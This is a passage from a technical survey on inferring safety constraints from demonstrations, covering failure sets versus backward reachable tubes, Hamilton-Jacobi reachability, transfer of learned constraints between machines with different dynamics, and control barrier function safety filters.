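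The proof that inferred hard constraints remain safe in a new environment covers only rule-breaking actions that would earn extra reward in both the new environment and the original one, because the learner has no evidence about actions that were unattractive in the original.

Yue and colleagues also bound how far a transferred cost function can leave the agent's objective below its best achievable value, again assuming an entropy bonus. The bound grows with the difference between the old and new dynamics and with the shortfall that the new reward would already cause under the old dynamics. Its constants are so large that, on a grid with 49 cells, eight actions, a discount factor of 0.7, rewards between 0 and 1 and an entropy weight of 1, the bound is more than $10^{12}$ times the shortfall under the old dynamics. This is too loose to guarantee good performance in any realistic transfer.

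The experiments by Yue and colleagues are evidence against keeping a penalty at a fixed size, but they don't show that a learner should avoid penalties during training. Hugessen and colleagues suggest learning the penalty and then using it as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. On the ten-cell grid, the agent would treat the penalty of 3 as a sign that the cell is forbidden and avoid the cell whatever the reward at the goal. Hugessen and colleagues did not test this idea on new tasks.

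For a soft limit, the learner can use the expert's own total penalty as the new limit. In the two-action example with rewards of 0 and 2, the penalty on the second action is 0.90 and the expert takes that action 75% of the time, so its average penalty is about 0.68. An agent held to that limit will choose the second action at most 75% of the time, even if the reward for it rises to 500.

The conversion works only if the penalty applies only to what is forbidden. A bonus for the expert's detour would explain the expert's choice just as well as a penalty on the shortcut would, but it wouldn't show where the forbidden cell is. Hugessen and colleagues try to prevent this by pushing costs to be positive, which means the costs can only discourage the agent.

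A penalty learned from one task may also miss some of the limits. In the coin-toss example, the expert who gets more reward for the second action reveals a penalty on that action alone. When converted into a constraint, this penalty correctly limits the second action to half the time but doesn't limit the first. An agent that gets more reward for the first action in its next task would then take that action every time.

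## States that are forbidden and states from which failure is unavoidable

An expert avoids both the states that break a rule and the states from which breaking it is unavoidable. A driver who must not hit a tree, for example, also avoids every situation in which it is too late to brake. Both kinds of state are missing from the demonstrations, and a learner may be unable to tell them apart. This matters most when someone applies the inferred constraint to a machine that moves differently.

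Suppose a fallen tree blocks a narrow road, so that a driver can only brake. The state of the car is its distance from the tree and its speed. The failure set contains the states that themselves count as a violation, which here means that the car is touching the tree. At speed $v$, a car that slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop:

| Deceleration | From 10 m/s | From 20 m/s | From 30 m/s |
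|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 6 m | 25 m | 56 m |
| 4 m/s² | 13 m | 50 m | 113 m |

The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every other state from which the car can no longer avoid entering that set. A car 30 m from the tree at 20 m/s is outside the tube with the better brakes and inside it with the worse ones. The failure set is the same for both cars, since the tree doesn't move, but the tube depends on the dynamics.

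The formal definition also allows for disturbances such as wind. Let $\xi^{\pi_a,\pi_d}_{s}(t)$ be the state at time $t$ of a system that starts in state $s$, where $\pi_a$ chooses the controls and $\pi_d$ the disturbances. The tube of a failure set $\mathcal{F}$ is

$$\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})=\{\,s:\ \text{for every }\pi_a\text{ there are a }\pi_d\text{ and a }t\geq 0\text{ with }\xi^{\pi_a,\pi_d}_{s}(t)\in\mathcal{F}\,\}.$$

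### Why safe demonstrations fit both

Qadri and colleagues prove that, given the same objective, an expert who avoids the failure set and an expert who avoids its tube have the same best policies. An expert who never hits the tree never enters the tube, because entering it would lead to a collision. An expert who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which is part of it. Both experts can therefore choose from the same policies.

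The same argument applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies within the tube. A rule against coming within 5 m of the tree at more than 15 m/s, added to the rule against hitting it, would change nothing for either car, since neither could stop in time anyway. Demonstrating more tasks doesn't help, because the proof holds for every objective.

The proof requires that an expert who enters the tube goes on to fail. A racing driver can cross a finishing line at full speed 10 m before a wall if the run ends at the line. An expert who only ever drives in a light breeze can safely enter states from which failure would be unavoidable in a gale. The equivalence holds only if runs continue long enough for the failure to happen and the expert has to be safe against the same disturbances that define the tube.

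### Why exact training returns the tube

The demonstrations fit the failure set, the tube and every set in between, so the training method determines which one the learner returns. Qadri and colleagues prove that exact constraint learning with an entropy bonus returns the tube after one round.

The learner starts with nothing forbidden and finds the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. It then trains a classifier $c$ to give higher values to the states $s^+$ that this policy visits than to the states $s^-$ that the expert visits, by maximising

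$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(s^+)-c(s^-)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If $c$ can be any function, the best choice is, up to a constant,

$$c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_E$ are the shares of time that the unconstrained policy and the expert spend in state $s$. If the policy spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, the value is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the expert never goes there at all, the value is infinite, and the learner counts the state as forbidden.

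The entropy bonus makes the unconstrained policy visit every state. The theorem assumes that the expert also maximises entropy, and so visits every state outside the tube. The states that the unconstrained policy visits and the expert does not are then exactly those in the tube.

This learner forbids everything the expert never did, as do the entropy-seeking learners in earlier sections. It avoids forbidding too much only because the theorem assumes an expert who does everything that is safe.

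### Safe places that the expert cannot reach

Even an expert who takes every permitted action can miss some safe states. Suppose a five-by-five courtyard has one paved cell in the middle, surrounded by eight cells of flower beds that a robot may not enter. The robot can stand still, so it could wait on the paved cell forever without breaking the rule. The tube therefore contains only the eight beds.

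If every demonstration starts in the outer ring, the expert visits only those 16 cells. The unconstrained policy walks across the flower beds and visits all 25. The classifier therefore forbids the other nine cells, including the paved one. Further rounds of training can't correct the mistake, because a policy that avoids all nine cells already behaves just like the expert.

The theorem as stated is therefore too strong. The learner actually returns

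$$\hat C = R_{\text{all}}\setminus R_{\text{safe}},$$

where $R_{\text{all}}$ contains the states that the unconstrained policy can reach from the starting states, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ contains those that the expert can reach without entering the tube. This equals the tube if the unconstrained policy can reach all of the tube, and if the expert has a safe route to every state outside the tube that the policy can reach. Starting some demonstrations on the paved cell would be enough to satisfy the second condition in the courtyard.

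The problem can also arise without an enclosed area. Suppose that drivers start from rest on both sides of the fallen tree, in cars that accelerate at no more than 4 m/s². A car that starts right beside the tree is travelling at 8.9 m/s at most after 10 m. Driving away from the tree at 12 m/s when 10 m past it is safe, but these cars can reach that state only by driving through the tree, which an unconstrained policy in a simulator might do. The learner would therefore forbid the state. This doesn't restrict these cars, since they can't get there safely, but it would restrict a car that accelerated twice as fast, which could.

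Yue and colleagues explicitly assume coverage in their theorem on how well transferred cost functions perform. Every policy must spend at least some minimum share of the time in each permitted state. One way to ensure this is to start some runs in each permitted state. With 17 permitted cells in the courtyard, all equally likely as starting points, and a discount factor of 0.9, every cell would get at least 0.1/17 of the discounted time, or about 0.6%.

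Limited data weaken the result further, because a state that the expert could visit may be missing from the recordings. If the expert passes through a state in one run out of 10,000, there is a 98.5% chance that 150 demonstrations will all miss it. The state will then look forbidden if an unconstrained policy visits it more often.

### Two simulated cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated Dubins car, a model whose state is the car's position and heading. The car had to reach a goal without entering a circle of radius 1. Its agile and clumsy versions both had a nominal forward speed of 0.6. The agile version could adjust its forward speed and its turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the clumsy version by up to 0.7. A disturbance could push either version at up to 0.6 along each axis.

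Without the disturbance, either car could cancel its nominal speed and stop at once, so each tube would be no larger than the obstacle. If the disturbance pushes a car at 0.6 towards an obstacle straight ahead, the agile car can reverse at 0.9 and still back away at 0.3. The clumsy car can reverse at only 0.1, so it keeps moving towards the obstacle at 0.5 unless it turns away in time.

To compute the true tubes, they used a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It begins with a function $h(s)$ that gives the distance to the obstacle and is negative inside it. In discrete time steps, the method sets $V=h$ and then repeats the update

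$$V(s)\leftarrow\min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a\min_d V(s')\big\}$$

until nothing changes, where $s'$ is the state that follows when the car takes action $a$ and meets disturbance $d$. The final $V(s)$ is the closest that the car will come to the obstacle if it steers as well as possible against the worst disturbance. Where it is negative, the car can't avoid the obstacle, so the state is in the tube.

For each version of the car, they trained an expert that knew where the obstacle was and recorded about 150 of its demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm on each set. The maps of the learned constraints resembled the computed tubes, and the clumsy car's constraint was larger than the agile car's, as the theory predicts.

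This is mainly visual evidence. Qadri and colleagues also cite classification scores in support of the match, but they label these scores as a comparison with the failure set. Such scores measure how far a learned constraint departs from the obstacle, so they can't show whether the extra area is the tube or somewhere the expert didn't go. Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to limited coverage. More tasks would have helped, but the algorithm has to train a new policy for every task in every round.

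The distinction between forbidden states and states from which failure is unavoidable may have attracted little attention because experiments on constraint inference commonly use agile systems. An agile system can avoid failure from almost any state that isn't already forbidden, so the learned constraint looks like the actual rule.

For someone who will use the same machine, the tube may be the more useful of the two. A policy trained with the tube doesn't have to crash to learn that it should have braked earlier, so it should need fewer samples. Demonstrations might also provide tubes that are impractical to compute. The numerical method used a grid of 200 points along each of three dimensions, or 8 million points in total. A system with six dimensions would need 64 trillion at the same resolution.

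### Moving the constraint to another machine

A constraint learned from a car with weak brakes forbids too much for a car with good brakes. When a tree blocks the road, the constraint requires a clear distance of 50 m at 20 m/s, although the car with good brakes needs only 25 m. A planner that obeys the constraint cannot use the other 25 m, because the constraint does not distinguish the tree from the space in front of it.

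Conversely, a constraint learned from an agile robot forbids too few states for a clumsy one. Qadri and colleagues warn that a clumsy robot that trains with such a constraint will probably enter unsafe regions while it explores. For example, at 20 m/s and 30 m from the tree, the car with weak brakes obeys the constraint learned from the car with good brakes, but it can no longer avoid the tree.

This is a serious problem for a controller that checks only whether the present state is permitted. A planner that looks far enough ahead, using the weak car's own dynamics, would get the right answer. It would find that from 30 m the car is bound to break the borrowed constraint before it stops, and that it must start braking at 50 m. In general, if the agile system's tube lies within the clumsy system's, then

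$$\mathrm{BRT}_{\text{clumsy}}\big(\mathrm{BRT}_{\text{agile}}(\mathcal{F})\big)=\mathrm{BRT}_{\text{clumsy}}(\mathcal{F}).$$

A clumsy car that never hits the tree always stays outside its own tube, so it also stays outside the agile car's smaller tube. Replacing the tree with the agile car's tube as the constraint rules out none of the clumsy car's safe paths. It is therefore better to collect demonstrations from the most agile machine available, provided that whoever uses the constraint plans ahead with the new machine's dynamics.

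This no longer works if neither tube contains the other. For example, a lorry may steer better than a car but brake worse. Each can then escape some situations that the other can't, so each vehicle's constraint would forbid some states that are safe for the other.

Yue and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for transferred hard constraints, but it covers only violations that both environments share. Keeping up speed 40 m from the tree is a mistake only for the car with weak brakes, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and a constraint learned from the other car might not forbid it.

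A constraint that is independent of the task can still depend on the dynamics. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes a method that splits an inferred reward into a task part and a residual that penalises violations. The aim is to learn the residual with one object and reuse it with others with different dynamic properties, and the tests covered 6,000 simulated environments for carrying trays, wiping and following walls. But a robot carrying a full glass must slow down earlier than one carrying a book, whatever the task. A residual learned from the glass could reflect this extra caution as well as the rule against spilling.

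### Trying to recover the failure set

Qadri and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a way to remove the effect of the dynamics. They would collect demonstrations from several systems that move differently, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. The failure set would remain forbidden because it lies inside every system's tube, but states from which at least one system can avoid failure would be allowed.

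How well this would work depends on which systems are available. If the tubes are nested, their intersection is just the smallest tube, so adding a car that brakes at 4 m/s² to one that brakes at 8 m/s² doesn't shrink the forbidden set. Even a car that brakes at 16 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop from 20 m/s. Systems with different strengths, such as the lorry and the car, would shrink the set more. But if no system can stop instantly or swerve at the last moment, some states just in front of the tree will stay forbidden.

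The intersection would also remove some errors in the individual constraints. For example, a paved cell that walking robots can't reach would become permitted if a flying robot visited it. But if even one constraint wrongly permitted part of the failure set, the intersection would permit that part for every robot.

They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics and that the new system can match. On the blocked road, position is such a feature. Drivers who stop close to the tree pass through every position before it, though not at every speed. Nothing in their driving would therefore lead a classifier trained only on position to forbid more than the tree. This may help explain why the position-only constraint that Anwar and colleagues learned from the Ant robot worked on a very different robot.

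A constraint learned from one machine may not suit another, even if it depends only on position. A car without a reverse gear can't get out of a dead-end alley that is too narrow to turn in, whatever its speed or heading when it enters. The car would never enter the alley in a demonstration, so a position constraint learned from its demonstrations would also forbid the alley to a robot that can walk out backwards.

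A learner that knows the dynamics can keep them separate from the rule. Chou and colleagues do this by counting a state as guaranteed unsafe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids it. As long as their assumptions hold, the true failure set is one of those constraints. Every state that qualifies is therefore in the failure set, not just in the tube, and remains forbidden when the dynamics change.

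Errors in the assumed dynamics would undermine this separation. If a learner's model has a car braking at 8 m/s² when it can manage only 4, the driver will seem to start braking twice as far from the tree as necessary. The learner may then attribute the early braking to a rule instead of the limits of the brakes. Zhang and colleagues, who have to learn the dynamics, analyze how sensitive the recovered constraint is to such errors when the constraint's form is known.

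### Turning the tube into a safety filter

Some applications require the tube, not just the failure set. A safety filter, for example, must intervene while a collision is still avoidable, so it has to identify the states from which a collision is unavoidable. Yang and Sibai therefore treat the result of Qadri and colleagues as an advantage and use constraint inference to train control barrier functions.

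A control barrier function $B(x)$ is zero or positive on a set of states that the system can stay inside forever. In a simple form, every state must offer some control $u$ for which

$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha B(x)\geq 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer $B$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For a robot that can change its velocity at once, $B$ can be the distance to a wall. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m away and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away. Distance alone won't do for a car with momentum, because at 1 m and 20 m/s no brake could satisfy the inequality. The filter takes the command of a reference controller that ignores safety and replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition.

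Yang and Sibai train such a function by alternating between training the filter and training the constraint. They run the reference controller from random starting points, use the current constraint network to label the states it visits as safe or unsafe, and train the barrier function on these labels. They then run the filtered controller and retrain the constraint network to separate the states this controller visits from the expert's.

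They compared the result with a barrier function trained on true safety labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that counts the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each entry gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, then the share that reached the goal.

| Scenario | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0%; 10% | 0%; 81% | 0%; 86% |
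| Inverted pendulum | 5%; 95% | 0.2%; 99.8% | 0.6%; 99.4% |
| Dubins car at fixed speed | 69%; 6% | 1.8%; 98% | 0.3%; 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75%; 0% | 17%; 77% | 1.5%; 98% |

The learned constraint did nearly as well as the true labels in the first three scenarios. On the pendulum, it marked most of the failure set as unsafe, along with states that lead to it, as the theory predicts. With the learned constraint, the quadrotor collided more than ten times as often as with the true labels. The learner had only 60 demonstrations to cover the quadrotor's six-dimensional state space.

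Part of the quadrotor's poor performance came from a shortcut in training. To save time, Yang and Sibai trained the barrier function only in the last round and used a coarse search over possible commands in earlier rounds. Without the shortcut, collisions fell from 17% to 9% and successes rose from 77% to 88%, but training took about 25% longer.

In the first scenario, the robot could stop instantly, so its tube was no larger than its failure set and the correct constraint was a circle of radius 1. The learned constraint included this circle but also forbade areas far from it, because the demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle and left those areas poorly covered. The scores hardly reflect this error because the test routes crossed the same central area as the demonstrations.

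The filters were also sensitive to the threshold above which the constraint network's output counts as unsafe. In the theorem, every state in the tube has an infinite value, so any threshold gives the same answer. A real network produces intermediate values. Yang and Sibai set the threshold to 0.6 in two scenarios, 0.4 in another and 0.3 in the fourth. They recommend choosing the threshold by testing several values on validation data.

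If the expert is itself a robot with a safety filter, an observer that knows the filter's structure can infer the constraints from individual actions. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots that share a space without exchanging messages. Each robot infers the others' constraints while moving, by observing the results of their filtered actions. The paper gives sufficient conditions for recovering the constraints, proves that the inference converges, and reports tests on four-legged robots. The accompanying planner is guaranteed to be safe only if the constraints become active at a large enough distance.
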